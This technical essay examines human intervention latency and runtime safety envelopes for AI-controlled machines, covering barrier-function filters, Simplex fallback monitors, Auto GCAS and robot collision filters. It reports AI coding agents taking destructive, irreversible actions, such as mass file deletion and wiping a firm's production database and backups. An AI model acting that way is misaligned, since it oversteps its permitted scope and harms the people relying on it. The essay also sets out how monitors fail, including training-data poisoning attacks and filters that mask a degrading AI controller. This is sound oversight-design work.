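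The halting time has to cover whatever the person must do after stepping in. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition*, had 57 people take over a simulated car at 100 km/h and steer around a crash ahead. Safety and comfort were best when drivers had about five to six seconds left after taking control. A supervisor needs such an allowance only if they have to do more than press a stop button, such as guide a robot's arm away from a child by hand. There's no reason to expect that allowance to be the same length as the drivers'.

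Engineers in other industries make the same comparison. Akintoye and Harrow (2016), in *Determination of Alarm Safety Response Time*, calculate the time available in a chemical plant by dividing the gap between the alarm setting and the danger limit by the rate at which the reading changes. In their design for a petrochemical plant, one alarm sounds when the gas leaving a compressor reaches 80°C, and the limit is 120°C. At a hypothetical rise of 10°C a minute, operators would have four minutes. Real rates vary during a fault, so the engineers also ran simulations. In all three faults they describe, the time available was well below the 20 to 30 minutes that industry guidance recommends for a safety alarm. They concluded that relying on an operator to respond to an alarm would not be effective protection.

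The UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) expects automatic protection against any fault that develops in less than about 30 minutes. ONR's *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024) explains that this is a design principle, not a figure derived from an analysis of how long operators need. The principle exists because people are most likely to make mistakes just after something goes wrong, when they face many alarms and don't yet understand the situation.

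Some people can get credit for acting sooner. ONR's example is a crane driver, who is already engaged in the task, can see the fault clearly and always responds the same way, by stopping the crane. A robot's supervisor with a stop button is in a similar position if they are watching and the fault is obvious, but less so if they have to work out whether an odd movement is a fault.

### Why the average misleads

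A simple model shows why the test needs a high percentile. Assume that latency follows a lognormal distribution, which means that its logarithm follows the familiar bell curve. Let the median be 2.5 seconds and let $\sigma$, the standard deviation of the logarithm, be 0.5. These values are illustrative and do not describe any real group of supervisors. The mean and the 99th percentile are then

$$2.5\,e^{0.5^2/2} \approx 2.8 \text{ s} \qquad\text{and}\qquad 2.5\,e^{2.326 \times 0.5} \approx 8.0 \text{ s},$$

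where 2.326 is the number of standard deviations that separates the middle of a bell curve from its 99th percentile. The next table gives the share of interventions that come too late for different amounts of time, after subtracting the time the system needs to halt.

| Time for the person to intervene | Share that come too late |
|---|---|
| 2.8 s (the mean) | 40% |
| 5 s | 8% |
| 8 s | 1% |
| 11.7 s | 0.1% |

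A designer who allowed for the mean latency would have a safeguard that failed two times in five.

The spread of response times matters as much as the median. In its method for estimating how often operators fail, the NRC, the US nuclear regulator, recommends a lognormal curve for the time they need, because most crews finish near the median while a few take much longer. For actions inside a control room, it suggests a $\sigma$ of 0.28, which would lower the 99th percentile in the example from 8.0 seconds to 4.8. But the NRC warns that 0.28 may be too optimistic even for work elsewhere in the same plant, so using it for someone watching a robot at home would be risky.

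Choosing the 99th percentile means accepting that one intervention in a hundred will come too late. For a fleet of robots with 1,000 such incidents a year, that is ten late interventions a year, which may be tolerable if the harm is a broken plate but not if it is a burn.

People also make mistakes when they have enough time. The NRC's method combines the probability of acting too late, $P_t$, with the probability of getting the action wrong, $P_c$:

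$$P = 1 - (1 - P_c)(1 - P_t).$$

If 1% of interventions come too late and 5% go wrong for some other reason, such as pressing the wrong button, about 6% fail.

### How much harm happens before the system stops

The time test gives a yes or no answer, but a designer also needs to know how much harm a late or successful intervention leaves behind. If a system does harm at a steady rate $r$ and the latency is $L$, the total is

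$$D = rL + D_{\text{halt}},$$

where $D_{\text{halt}}$ is the harm done while halting. Here is the first part of the sum, $rL$, for three invented systems, with a delay of three seconds and then with the eight seconds from the lognormal example:

| System | Rate | After 3 s | After 8 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | 30 commands a second | 90 commands | 240 commands |
| Robot arm | 0.5 m a second | 1.5 m | 4 m |
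| Order router | 1,000 orders a second, $5,000 each | $15 million | $40 million |

The time it takes to halt the system adds to these totals. If the order router needs another fifth of a second to stop, for example, it sends up to 200 more orders, worth $1 million.

The table lists only activity, so the designer still has to estimate how much harm that activity would cause. Ninety pointer movements across an empty desktop do no harm. The router's $15 million is the value of its orders, and if the firm has to reverse them at prices 2% worse, it loses $300,000. The arm's 1.5 metres of movement cause harm only if something is in the way.

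When harm grows steadily, multiplying its rate by the average latency gives the average harm per incident before halting, which an insurer would want to know. The high-percentile latency indicates how bad a single incident could get.

Intervening late is still worthwhile when harm builds up steadily. According to TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds*, a developer reported in September 2026 that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. The account comes from a Reddit post that has since disappeared. If the pace was constant, the agent deleted about 468 files a second. Stopping it after eight seconds would have limited the loss to about 3,700 files, and stopping it after 30 seconds would still have saved about 70% of the files.

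Reducing the rate $r$ reduces the harm in proportion, and "Limiting rate and total exposure, with the evidence from trading" covers how to cap the rate.

### Stopping distance

For anything that moves, the harm formula becomes a formula for stopping distance. Until the brakes act, a machine moving at speed $v$ covers $vL$. If it then slows at a constant deceleration $a$, it takes $v/a$ seconds to stop, at an average speed of $v/2$, so it covers another $v^2/2a$. The total is

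$$d = vL + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

If the hypothetical arm's brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second, an arm moving at 0.5 m/s travels 1.5 metres during the person's three-second delay and then about 6 centimetres while braking. Better brakes would hardly shorten the stopping distance, because nearly all of it comes from the delay. With an eight-second delay, the arm could move at only about 6 centimetres a second if it had to stop within half a metre, which is too slow for most housework.

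Braking matters more at road speeds, because doubling the speed doubles the distance covered during the delay but quadruples the braking distance. The Tempe car covered about 64.5 feet a second and needed about 70 feet to brake. With a three-second delay, it would have needed $194 + 70 = 264$ feet to stop, more than the 243 feet it had after the bend, and would have hit the pedestrian. With a 2.4-second delay, it would have stopped in about 225 feet, before reaching the pedestrian.

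The formula assumes that the machine holds its speed until the brakes act. A fault that makes it accelerate would lengthen the distance.

### Harm that comes all at once, and harm people can undo

Some harm happens all at once, so it has no rate. In April 2026, a coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 deleted the main database of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the agent did this with a single request to the firm's cloud provider, Railway. The same request wiped the backups on Railway's storage volumes, and the outage lasted 30 hours. The harm formula doesn't help here, because once the request has gone out, stopping the agent sooner prevents no more of the harm. Only the time test applies, and the person has to act before the agent sends the request.

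*Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency kill switches and rollbacks might not work on AI agents, which can act faster than people and take irreversible actions.

Making harm reversible changes the result of the test by delaying the point at which the loss becomes permanent. When the agent caused its damage, a person who deleted a volume through Railway's website had 48 hours to undo the deletion, but a program that sent the same instruction directly could not undo it. Railway (2026) has since extended the 48-hour delay to instructions from programs, which increases the time available before permanent loss from almost nothing to 172,800 seconds.

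A 48-hour undo window gives nearly any supervisor enough time to respond to an alert, but somebody still has to notice the problem. If an agent deletes a database at six on a Friday evening and nobody looks until Monday, the 48 hours will have passed. The NRC's conditions for assuming that operators will recover from an error are a useful check on any undo feature: there must be a way to reverse the error, something must reveal it in time, and a particular person must be responsible for watching for it.

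Undoing an action may also restore less than people expect. According to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026), Railway eventually recovered the PocketOS data, apparently in full, after early messages had suggested that it couldn't. The car rental firms still lost 30 hours to the disruption. A designer should therefore time the permanent loss and the disruption as separate hazards, and should count data as recoverable only if someone has tested restoring it.

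*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) calls for a confirmation prompt before high-impact actions and for undo where it is technically feasible. A prompt works for a request to delete a database because a person can read the request. Undo is often better when a system deletes the database through a stream of small pointer movements. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) similarly recommends matching human intervention to the risk and reversibility of each action. In continuous control, the designer has to do this for the hazards that a sequence of commands could cause.

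Fewer actions can be undone in physical systems and markets. A robot can reopen a drawer, but it can't reverse a burn to someone's hand. A trading firm can cancel an order until someone accepts it. After that, it can only trade back at the market price.

### When the first sign is clear only afterwards

The time test starts at the first detectable sign of trouble, but people often identify that sign only after the failure, when they know what to look for. Nobody could have known before the Tempe crash that there would be 5.6 seconds of warning.

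A warning sign that looks obvious in a log may not have been obvious at the time. *ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) tested AI supervisors on 62 failed runs in which AI agents did simulated office work, such as issuing refunds. In one version, the supervisor saw the whole run, knew it had failed, and could replace any one action to try to rescue it. In the other, it watched the run unfold without knowing how it would end, and could step in once, just before an irreversible action. GPT-6.1 Sol was among the best at diagnosing the failures afterwards but the weakest of the five live supervisors, and it scored 14.5 points lower live than in hindsight on the same runs. Part of that gap may come from the limit on when live supervisors could step in, and people may differ from models.

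The time available can be compared with a supervisor's latency only if both are measured from the same sign. Suppose a robot's force sensor records a weakening grip six seconds before a glass falls, but the supervisor can see the glass slipping only one second before it falls and takes 2.5 seconds from then to stop the robot. The supervisor is 1.5 seconds late. Subtracting the 2.5 seconds from the sensor's six would wrongly show 3.5 seconds to spare. An alarm on the force sensor could let the supervisor detect the earlier sign and gain up to five seconds.

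Nuclear regulators differ on this starting point. ONR starts its 30 minutes when the operator gets an indication of the problem, while the association of Western European regulators starts them at the event that caused it. ONR's choice is safer to copy when detection is slow, because it doesn't count time before anyone could have known about the fault.

Even with the right sign, the time available will vary between faults. The designer can introduce faults in a simulator, at different speeds and in different situations, and record how long each takes to cause harm. The NRC recommends treating these times as a range and calculating the probability that the time required exceeds the time available. It warns that using a single value for the time available makes the risk look smaller than it is.

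The lognormal example shows by how much. With exactly eight seconds to intervene, 1% of interventions came too late. Now suppose that eight seconds is only the median, and that the time available has its own lognormal spread with a $\sigma$ of 0.5, unrelated to how fast the person responds. The probability of being too late becomes

$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(8/2.5)}{\sqrt{0.5^2 + 0.5^2}}\right) \approx 5\%,$$

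where $\Phi$ gives the share of a standard bell curve below a value. To get back to 1%, the median time available would have to rise to about 13 seconds.

A designer without enough data for this calculation can use a cruder margin. *Specifying SIF Response Time* (Dearden, 2022) cites a common rule of thumb that an automatic safety function should respond within half the time available. By that rule, a supervisor who may need 8 seconds to respond should have 16. But engineers chose that fraction by judgement, and they chose it for equipment, whose response time probably varies less than a person's.

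ONR also advises checking whether a small delay would have a disproportionate effect. If a supervisor needs eight seconds to intervene and has an estimated nine, a fault that develops 15% faster than expected will scald someone before the supervisor can stop it.

Nobody can calculate how long a person would have to stop the harm from an unforeseen fault, because there is no known warning sign to measure from. It is prudent to assume the person will have no time, so protection has to come from limits that hold whatever the cause, such as a region the robot's arm cannot leave.

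## Keeping commands inside an approved envelope

The simplest envelope is a list of fixed limits on speed, force, position or price. A small program between the AI and the motors or the market clamps each command, changing any value outside the limits to the nearest limit. If the permitted range is −1 to 1 and the AI asks for 1.7, the motor receives 1. In *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, a tutorial on such protections, Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021) write this as $\max(-1, \min(1, u))$, where $u$ is the requested command.

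Clamping is fast, easy to test and indifferent to which AI produces the commands. But a sequence of commands can respect a limit throughout and still do harm:

| Fixed limit | A sequence that respects it and still does harm |
|---|---|
| Speed: at most 0.25 m/s | The arm slowly slides a glass off the counter |
| Force: at most 20 newtons | The gripper turns on a gas hob and leaves it unlit |
| Position: the hand stays above the counter | The hand tips boiling water over someone's fingers |
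| Price: at most $50.10 a share | The router fills the same parent order twice |

Fixed limits also don't account for how the safe value of one quantity can depend on another. An arm moving at 0.5 m/s is safe two metres from a wall but dangerous two centimetres from it. A single speed limit has to be low enough for the second case, which makes the robot needlessly slow everywhere else.

### Which states are safe

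A system can also be within its limits but unable to avoid breaking them. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 mph. The car has not yet broken the rule "do not touch the wall", but no brakes could stop it in time.

Engineers distinguish the states that break no rule now from the *safe set*, the smaller group of states from which the controller can keep obeying the rules indefinitely. They describe a safe set with a function $h(x)$, where $x$ is the system's state, such as its positions and speeds. The function is positive inside the set, zero on its boundary and negative outside.

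Suppose an arm is moving towards a wall at speed $v$. It is $d$ metres away, must stay at least $d_{\min}$ away, and can slow down at a rate $a$. Rearranging the stopping-distance formula, with no delay, gives

$$h = 2a(d - d_{\min}) - v^2.$$

If the arm brakes at 2 m/s² and has 0.4 metres to spare, it is in the safe set at any speed up to about 1.26 m/s. If it picks up a heavy pan and can brake only half as hard, the highest safe speed falls to about 0.89 m/s. The safe set shrinks even though the wall and the rule stay the same, because it depends on what the machine can do.

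For a machine with many joints, calculating the largest safe set may be impractical. Engineers then use a smaller set that they can prove is safe, which rules out some movements that would have been harmless.

### The barrier condition and the nearest permitted command

Once the engineer has a safe set, the filter needs a rule for keeping the system inside it. In the 1940s the mathematician Mitio Nagumo proved that a system stays in such a set if $h$ never decreases at the boundary. This rule is awkward to use directly because it has no effect until the system reaches the boundary. Forbidding $h$ from ever decreasing would be too strict, since a robot could then never move closer to a wall.

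Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, survey a condition that avoids both problems:

$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h,$$

where $\alpha$ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The system may use up its safety margin, but only at a rate proportional to the margin that remains. It can approach the boundary quickly from far away and slowly from nearby, and it can't cross. If some available command satisfies the condition in every state, $h$ is a *control barrier function*. The general version replaces $\alpha h$ with any function of $h$ that increases steadily and is zero at zero.

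Take a robot 0.5 metres from a wall with a minimum distance of 0.1 metres and $\alpha = 2$ per second. Assume for now that its motors follow a speed command immediately, so that $h$ can be just the distance to spare, $d - 0.1 = 0.4$ metres. Moving towards the wall at speed $v$ reduces $h$ at the rate $v$, so the condition becomes

$$-v \ge -2 \times 0.4, \qquad\text{or}\qquad v \le 0.8 \text{ m/s}.$$

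If the AI requests 1.2 m/s, the filter passes on 0.8. The cap then tightens as the robot gets closer:

| Distance from wall | $h$ | Permitted speed towards the wall |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 m | 0.40 m | Up to 0.8 m/s |
| 0.30 m | 0.20 m | Up to 0.4 m/s |
| 0.15 m | 0.05 m | Up to 0.1 m/s |
| 0.10 m | 0 | None |
| 0.05 m | −0.05 m | Must back away at 0.1 m/s or more |

At the requested speed, the robot would have reached the minimum distance in a third of a second. With the filter, it still has about 5 centimetres to spare after one second and less than 1 centimetre after two. Ames and colleagues point out that if noise or a modelling error pushes the system outside the safe set, the same condition drives it back, as the last row shows.

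Real commands have several parts, so the filter chooses the permitted command closest to the AI's:

$$u = \arg\min_{u}\; \|u - u_{\text{AI}}\|^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\alpha h.$$

This is a quadratic program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. If the AI commands 1.2 m/s towards the wall and 0.3 m/s along it, the filter reduces the first speed to 0.8 m/s and leaves the second unchanged, because motion along the wall doesn't affect $h$.

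$\alpha$ determines how early the filter limits the robot's speed. With $\alpha = 1$, the cap at half a metre is 0.4 m/s. With $\alpha = 5$, it is 2 m/s, so the request for 1.2 m/s goes through unchanged and the robot has to slow down more sharply later.

This kind of filter can be built without knowing how the AI works. For example, the Robotarium is a laboratory that lets people anywhere run their own code on a swarm of small wheeled robots. Hobbs and colleagues explain that checking every user's program in advance would be too slow, so the laboratory runs the programs unchecked and uses barrier functions to keep the robots from colliding.

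This helps human oversight because a person can approve $h$, $\alpha$ and the minimum distance once, without time pressure, and the filter then applies them to every command. But they have to suit what the machine can physically do. Suppose the wall robot can slow down by only 2 metres per second every second. At 1.6 metres from the wall, the cap is 3 m/s, and from that speed the robot needs 2.25 metres to stop. It would hit the wall because its motors couldn't brake as hard as the filter required. A fixed top speed of 1 m/s would solve the problem, because following the cap would then never require harder braking than the robot can manage. Using the earlier $h$, which takes speed into account, would also solve it.

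*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) studies this conflict between safety limits and motor limits, which can leave the quadratic program with no solution. For systems with linear equations of motion, the paper derives tests that identify in advance the states where a solution exists. A designer should ask for the result of such a test, and ask what the machine will do when no permitted command exists.

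### What sampling and sensor delay do to the guarantee

The theorem assumes that the filter measures and corrects continuously. Real filters check at intervals and hold each command until the next check. At 0.8 m/s, the wall robot moves 4 millimetres between checks if the filter checks 200 times a second, which hardly matters. If the filter checked every half second, the robot would arrive exactly at the minimum distance. With 0.6 seconds between checks, it would end up 2 centimetres from the wall, even though it met the barrier condition at every check.

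The wall is an easy case because a constant speed uses up the margin at a constant rate. When a vehicle turns or an arm swings, the rate can change between checks, and the system may cross the boundary even if the interval is short. Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, show that adding an extra margin to the condition restores the guarantee. In their methods that bound how fast things can change, this extra margin grows in proportion to the interval.

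A larger margin limits what the machine can do. In Breeden and colleagues' simulations of a vehicle avoiding an obstacle and a spacecraft turning to a new orientation, their tighter margins let the machine complete the task in cases where an older, more cautious method failed. A slow filter needs a larger margin, so it can keep the machine safe but also prevent it from doing its job.

Engineers can instead accept a small overshoot. *Sample-and-Hold Safety with Control Barrier Functions* (2023) proves that the system stays within a slightly enlarged set if the error from sampling is small enough, which frequent sampling can ensure. Engineers then draw the envelope slightly inside the real danger limit. *Zero-Order Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2024) compares $h$ from one check to the next and adds a buffer to keep the system safe between checks.

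Sensor delay makes the filter work from an old position. If the robot has been approaching at 1.2 m/s and its distance reading is a tenth of a second old, a reading of 0.5 metres means it is really 0.38 metres away. The filter then allows 0.8 m/s when the correct cap is 0.56 m/s. A simple correction is to subtract from every reading the furthest the robot could have moved during the delay, here 12 centimetres. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) develops a more exact treatment for delays between choosing a command and carrying it out.

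The filter can use newer data than the AI does. A model that issues commands in chunks may be working from a camera image a second old, but a filter placed after it can check each command against a measurement taken milliseconds ago. This is a strong reason to put the filter as close to the motors as possible.

People and other moving objects need more room. If someone half a metre away walks towards the robot at 1 m/s, the distance shrinks even when the robot stands still. To satisfy the same condition, the robot has to back away at 0.2 m/s. If a cupboard behind it prevents that, no command at that moment will satisfy the filter, and the robot needed to act earlier.

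### Switching to a fallback controller

In the *Simplex architecture*, a monitor checks whether the system could still recover if the AI's next command went ahead. If it couldn't, a switch transfers control from the AI to a simpler fallback controller. Both this architecture and the barrier filter are forms of *runtime assurance*, the broader term for mechanisms that check and correct an unverified controller while it runs.

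In the version that looks ahead, the monitor does the following for each command:

1. It predicts the state the system would reach if it carried out the AI's command.
2. From that predicted state, it simulates the fallback controller's recovery.
3. If the recovery breaks no limits and ends in a safe state, the monitor lets the AI's command through.
4. Otherwise, the fallback controller takes over immediately.

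The fourth step works because the monitor allowed the previous command only after confirming that the fallback controller could recover from the resulting state, which is the state the system is in now. As long as the predictions are right and the system starts in a recoverable state, the fallback controller can always recover.

The right safe state depends on the machine. Hobbs and colleagues suggest stopping for a car, circling for an aeroplane and a safe orbit for a spacecraft. Switching the machine off is often the wrong fallback, as with aeroplanes and walking robots.

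Simplex intervenes more abruptly than a barrier filter. A car using Simplex might drive normally and then brake as hard as it can. If control returns to the AI as soon as the danger has passed and the AI immediately repeats the dangerous command, the two controllers may alternate rapidly and wear out the machine. Designers can prevent this by keeping the fallback controller in charge until it completes its manoeuvre or a person hands control back.

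The architecture is at least two decades old. According to *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017), engineers certify in advance that the fallback controller will keep the system in a region of safe operation. The reason to apply the architecture to AI is that the AI itself would be much harder to certify. Rushby, in *Assurance For Increasingly Autonomous (IA) Safety Critical Systems*, notes that under US aviation rules, no catastrophic failure should be expected in the whole life of an aircraft type, about a billion hours, while manufacturers can test for only about 100,000. After 100,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 100,000 without one is only about even. Engineers close that gap by scrutinising requirements and code, but a learned system has training data instead of explicit requirements. A monitor can be simple, with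 requirements that people can read, because checking an action is much easier than choosing one.

If a simple controller can do the job, Hobbs and colleagues advise using it without a monitor, because runtime assurance adds cost, parts that can fail and openings for attackers.

### Automatic ground collision avoidance

The US Air Force's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, is a Simplex system that has long been in service. The F-16's main controller is a human pilot, but the protection would work the same way if the controller were an AI. The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would take during a recovery and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. When the predicted path plus a buffer touches the ground, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity.

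In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a hard turn, and his F-16 fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor radioed him from another aircraft to recover at 12,500, 11,000 and 9,000 feet. Hobbs and colleagues report that the F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) took over at about the time of the third call and pulled the aircraft out less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The instructor had noticed and understood the trouble within seconds, but he could only give orders, which the student couldn't hear.

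*Auto GCAS*, an account by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably because the counts date from different times. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground, and the laboratory estimates that Auto GCAS can prevent 98% of these. Air Combat Command, which runs the Air Force's fighter units, reported that the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries over 103 test flights without a failure.

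The saves are persuasive because the plane would fairly clearly have crashed otherwise, at least when the pilot was unconscious. Calculating a success rate would also require the number of crashes the system should have prevented but didn't.

Pilots' willingness to leave the system on was as important as the calculations. The developers ranked doing no harm first, not interfering second and preventing collisions third. One pilot told researchers that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at different angles and speeds and started a recovery when they felt they had to. Engineers concluded from the results that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began with less than 1.5 seconds to spare. Pilots can also interrupt a recovery or switch the system off, and Hobbs and colleagues say the off switch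 helped pilots trust the system.

A monitor that waits until the last moment to intervene gives the main controller the most freedom, but leaves no time for a person to step in if the monitor fails. The average driver without an alert needs longer than that 1.5 seconds just to begin responding. A designer who wants a human supervisor to back up the monitor therefore has to make the envelope tighter.

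A crash in South Korea in May 2023 showed that the fault that endangers a pilot can also disable Auto GCAS. The U.S. Air Force's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* found that an F-16 partly lost electrical power about 11 seconds after take-off. The pilot was flying in cloud, and his main horizon display became unreliable without any failure warning. The same power loss disabled Auto GCAS and the button for starting a recovery manually. The pilot ejected safely at 710 feet, and the aircraft was destroyed.

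Auto GCAS is required not to act when a system it relies on has failed, because with a false horizon it might roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground. Disabling it was therefore not a design mistake. The weakness was that the pilot and Auto GCAS depended on the same source of information, so both lost it at the same time.

Auto GCAS also has an easier task than a household robot's filter would, because the ground is mapped and doesn't move, and one manoeuvre suits almost every emergency. In a kitchen, people and pans move about, and the right recovery may depend on whether the robot's arm is holding a knife or a bowl of soup.

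### Safe distances between cars

Cars need an envelope that accounts for the movement of other vehicles. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua proposed one in 2017, called *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*. As *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes* (Manheim, 2018) describes it, an automated car may use any driving policy as long as the car obeys rules about its position and speed relative to other cars. For example, it must stay far enough behind the car in front to stop safely even if that car brakes as hard as is physically feasible.

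The stopping-distance formula gives a simplified version of that rule. If both cars travel at speed $v$, the rear car responds after $\rho$ seconds, and the rear and front cars brake at rates $b_r$ and $b_f$, with the rear car no better at braking than the front one, the gap must be at least

$$v\rho + \frac{v^2}{2b_r} - \frac{v^2}{2b_f}.$$

At 30 m/s (67 mph), with a half-second response and braking rates of 6 m/s² for the rear car and 8 m/s² for the front car, the gap comes to about 34 metres. If a person had to brake and took 2.7 seconds to respond, the simulator average for a takeover, the gap would be about 100 metres. The formula leaves out any speeding up by the rear car when the front car brakes, which would require a longer gap.

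Manheim notes that if every car obeys the full set of rules, one can prove that they will never collide. That is a much stronger result than any amount of road testing could give, but it depends on every car obeying the rules. Human drivers cut in, and a front car that hits a stationary lorry stops faster than any brakes could stop it. The proof also holds only for the braking rates entered. If rain halves both rates, the 34-metre gap has to grow to about 53 metres.

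### Envelopes that people revise

David Manheim's own proposal is meant to handle changes such as rain. He argues that real-time approval would often defeat the purpose of using AI. Provable envelopes such as Responsibility-Sensitive Safety are good where they exist, but they require a full understanding of how the system behaves. Cruder limits, such as the circuit breakers that halt a falling market, don't require that understanding but give much less assurance.

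He proposes a *dynamic safety envelope* as a middle course. Automated tools monitor the system and its surroundings and, possibly with human help, set limits on what the AI may do. People revise those limits when circumstances change, taking as long as they need to understand the change. A regulator or industry body, rather than the company running the AI, could set the envelope.

Manheim's example is a program that bans accounts for spreading automated propaganda and learns from live data. An attacker might send messages designed to corrupt its training so that it bans accounts the attacker chooses. A statistical test for sudden changes could detect that these messages differ from earlier ones. The program could then stop, or leave the new data out of its training, until someone has reviewed it. The envelope might also require a person's approval before the program bans certain types of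 account.

He says that this would allow human oversight "without needing real-time oversight". The claim is reasonable for conditions that change slowly or predictably. For example, a parent can choose a stricter setting for a household robot before a toddler comes to stay. Auto GCAS already has a modest version of this, in which pilots can choose a normal buffer above the ground or a smaller, less protective one for low flying. A person has time to make the decision, which the system then applies faster than a person could.

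The claim is weaker for sudden changes, because the time test from the previous section applies to the envelope too. Here the time available runs from when the envelope stops being adequate until harm occurs, and the latency is the time it takes to notice the change, review it and put new limits in force. If a car company takes two hours to approve longer gaps after rain starts, its cars spend two hours about a third too close together. Similarly, nobody will have changed the setting if the toddler arrives unannounced.

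An automatic monitor therefore has to respond first, as the change detector does in Manheim's example. People no longer have to watch in real time, but the monitor's mistakes matter as much as a person's would. A detector that tests for sudden changes may also miss an attacker who alters the messages gradually.

A sensible rule would let the system tighten its own envelope immediately but require a person to loosen it. Cars could increase the gaps between them at the first sign of rain, and a person could review the decision later. This works only if the tighter envelope is safe. An attacker who can trigger false alarms could also use the rule to keep the system idle.

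Manheim calls the idea a stop-gap and says it may make systems only marginally safer. In 2018, he knew of no existing system of this class. He supports the idea with an argument and an example but no experiment, so it is best treated as a design to test.

### Where the guarantee stops

A mathematical guarantee about a safety filter applies to a model of the machine, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that it becomes invalid when the real system differs significantly from that model. Engineers can allow for this by assuming that disturbances, such as a gust of wind or a slippery floor, stay within some bound and requiring the safety condition to hold for every disturbance within it. This makes the envelope smaller.

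Sensor errors are just as serious. If the robot's sensor overestimates the distance to a glass wall by 15 centimetres, the filter will slow the robot smoothly towards a reading of 10 centimetres, but the robot will touch the glass when the reading is still 15.

The Tempe crash shows how hard it is to do better. Rushby lists it among three fatal crashes that monitors "would surely have prevented", but "surely" is too strong. A monitor that used the car's own predictions would have failed, because those were wrong until it was too late. Rushby has in mind a more independent monitor, perhaps using the same sensors, that only checks whether anything is in the way or approaching. That might well have worked, since the sensors did detect the pedestrian in time. But a simpler monitor might also have produced more of the false alarms that Uber feared, which Rushby himself calls a danger as well as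 a nuisance.

Envelopes can also conflict. An aircraft might be about to hit the ground and leave its permitted airspace at the same time. Hobbs and colleagues describe one design that deals with the most critical danger first, so the aircraft may leave its airspace while avoiding the ground. Another design considers both limits together and may find a manoeuvre that satisfies both, but it costs more and takes longer to build. If no manoeuvre can satisfy both, someone must have decided beforehand which limit may be broken.

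An effective filter can hide poor performance by the AI. If the AI starts asking for 1.2 m/s towards every wall, the robot's movements will still look careful because the filter corrects each request. Bainbridge warned about automation that compensates for a failure in this way until it no longer can. Auto GCAS notifies the pilot and records data whenever it acts. A robot's filter should similarly report how often it changes the AI's commands and by how much, so that a supervisor can see the AI getting worse while the filter can still correct those commands.

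The most basic limit is that the system must be able to calculate $h(x)$ from its measurements. Distance, speed, force and temperature are suitable, but many harms depend on what an object is, who owns it or what somebody intended. *LIBERO-Safety* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether robot models refuse harmful instructions separately from whether they avoid collisions. An engineer could keep a robot's hand 10 centimetres from every person in the house and still have no formula that stops the robot from filling the dog's water bowl with bleach.

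## How well envelopes work on robots run by learned models

A barrier filter can keep a robot away from an obstacle only if it has the obstacle's position. In the wall example, a sensor supplied a single distance. A robot clearing a kitchen table has to get the positions of a dozen objects from camera images. The filter also has to exempt the object the robot is reaching for, because the robot can't pick up a mug if the filter keeps it 10 centimetres away.

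Most vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and an instruction into movements, learn by imitation. People steer the robot through a task by remote control, and the model learns to produce similar movements from similar images. It learns no explicit rule against hitting things, so it may knock over a vase that was never in the way during training.

### Where the filter sits

In December 2025, Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *VLSA*, described a barrier filter that sits between such a model and the arm's controller. It works with an existing model and needs no retraining:

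1. At the start of a task, a separate vision-language model takes the instruction and a camera image and names the one object most likely to be in the way, such as "red milk carton".
2. An object detector finds the carton in the image, and depth cameras supply its position in three dimensions.
3. The software fits the smallest possible ellipsoid around the carton. A second ellipsoid surrounds the robot's hand.
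4. For each movement command, the filter finds the closest command that meets the barrier condition, with $h$ as the gap between the two ellipsoids.

The fourth step takes about a third of a millisecond, roughly a fiftieth of the time the model needs. The paper proves that the hand will never hit the carton if the first three steps chose the right object and the ellipsoids fully enclose both that object and the hand.

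### Collision tests in simulation

To test the filter, Hu and colleagues built SafeLIBERO, a set of 16 simulated household tasks with an obstacle either beside the target or across the robot's path. The model π0.5 collided in 83% of runs without the filter and 31% with it, over 1,600 runs. With the filter, it also finished 68% of tasks, up from 58%, partly because it no longer knocked obstacles into places where they hid the target. In the longest tasks, however, success fell from 54% to 46%.

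Those success figures include runs in which the robot hit something. A better measure is *safe success*, the share of runs in which the robot finishes the task without a collision. Agarwal (2026), in *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards*, reran the filter on the same tasks with a different model naming the obstacle. The collision rates were almost the same, which is reassuring for a result first obtained on the researchers' own benchmark. With the filter, safe success rose from 15% to 50%, so half of the runs still ended in a collision or an unfinished task.

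Moving obstacles are harder because the first three steps are slow. On the laptop in Agarwal's tests, naming and detecting the obstacle took about 1.6 seconds, so the filter does this only once, at the start. If the obstacle then moves 5 centimetres, the filter keeps little more than a quarter of its benefit.

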